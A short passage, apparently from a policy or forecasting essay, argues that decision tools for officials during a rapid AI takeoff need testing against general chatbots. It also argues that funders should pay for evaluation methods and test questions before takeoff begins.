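Officials will use something in any case, and if nobody offers them a carefully tested tool, they will ask a general chatbot, which may be less accurate and has no published record of its mistakes. This is a good reason to bring a tool forward only if it is better than the chatbot, so the schedule has to include testing. In a six-month takeoff, spending a month comparing the tool with a plain model would make it too late for up to 17% of the decisions it might have helped with. A funder should therefore pay for the method and the test questions before the takeoff starts.
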